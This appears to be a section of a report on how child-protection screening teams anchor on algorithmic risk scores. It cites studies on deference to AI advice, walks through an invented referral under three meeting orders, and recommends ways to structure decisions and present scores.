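Someone who first estimates 20, is advised 40 and settles on 30 has given the advice a weight of 0.5. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts gave an AI's advice an average weight of 0.51, and more under time pressure. They moved toward the advice whether or not doing so improved their answer.

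In *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025), people making urgent medical decisions, such as whether a patient needed a blood transfusion, were swayed much less. Of the 70 answers given when the AI was wrong, 55 were choices participants had made before seeing its recommendation and then kept, and only two were switches to a wrong answer. But 26 of the 55 were already wrong, so deciding early protected people from bad advice without ensuring that they answered correctly.

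Making a decision before seeing a machine's score doesn't guarantee that people will ignore it. The Douglas teams may have changed their decisions so little partly because the score predicted removal over two years, while they were deciding whether a new allegation justified a visit.

### One referral in both orders

In an invented referral, a teacher reports that a six-year-old girl came to school hungry and said she had made her own dinner because nobody was home. The teacher doesn't know how long she was alone. The family has four earlier referrals, all more than three years old, from when the mother was drinking heavily. The score is 17. Ana, the newest member of the team, remembers from another case that the girl's grandmother, who used to look after her in the evenings, went into hospital this month.

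If the team looks at the score last, the supervisor might begin by saying that the mother was probably just next door and that the drinking is long past. Two colleagues agree, and Ana says nothing. When someone opens the score, the supervisor attributes it to the old referrals, which is partly true, and the team closes the report.

If the supervisor starts by reading out the score of 17, the team spends its time on the mother's drinking, which seems to explain the number. The team decides to investigate, but Ana still hasn't spoken, so the investigator who visits the girl looks for alcohol and may not ask who is home in the evenings. If the family had recently moved from another state and had no local records, the score might have been 4, and the team would have deferred to it in the same way and closed the report.

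In a third version, before anyone speaks, everyone writes down a provisional decision and the fact they think matters most. Ana writes about the grandmother, and the facilitator reads out all the notes. The team now has reason to think the girl may be alone every evening, whatever the score turns out to be.

| Meeting | Decision if the score is 17 | Decision if the score is 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Score last, Ana silent | Close | Close |
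| Score first, Ana silent | Investigate | Close |
| Written notes, then discussion, then score | Investigate | Investigate |

The example assumes that Ana's fact is decisive and that she would write it down. It shows that changing when the team sees the score cannot make up for a fact that nobody mentions.

### Running the meeting

The evidence favors showing the score after each person has written down a view and the team has shared its facts, but before the team decides. Writing views down first preserves some independence, and a team that hasn't yet agreed has less to defend. No study has tested this exact order in child protection. A county could randomly assign referrals to this order or its usual one, then compare later harm among the children whose reports staff closed. Writing down views might add a minute to each referral, or about five minutes to a typical Douglas meeting.

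Screens should explain middling scores better. In the Colorado trial, a score of 15 was three quarters of the way up the scale, but the chance of removal was 14 percent, compared with 48 percent at a score of 20. Both counties' screens showed these percentages, yet staff talked only about the score. The screen could start with a sentence such as "14 of 100 children with this score entered foster care within two years", next to the average for all reported children. For scores near that average, it could add that the family's records give little reason to change the decision either way. When there is no score, as with some Douglas County reports that arrived after 5 p.m., the team should not guess one.

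Someone other than the supervisor should explain the score, so that doubting it doesn't mean contradicting the boss. In Douglas County, one person on the team could usually say what scores meant, but some staff did not know which records the model used, despite three hours of training. Whether the score supports the team's view or contradicts it, the person explaining it should correct mistakes, such as the belief that it counts criminal records. When a team quickly agrees with a very high or very low score, that person could also give the best argument that the score is wrong, since the Douglas County teams never did this on their own.

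A unanimous decision can hide an earlier disagreement. If a team is split three to two at first and later agrees to close a report, its notes should include the original split and the minority's main reason. Auditors could then check whether children came to more harm when the team was split at first than when it was unanimous from the start. If so, the county could send closures that began with a split to a second team. Leaving names out of the record would make it safer for someone like Ana to disagree with a supervisor, but the county couldn't learn whose doubts most often proved right.
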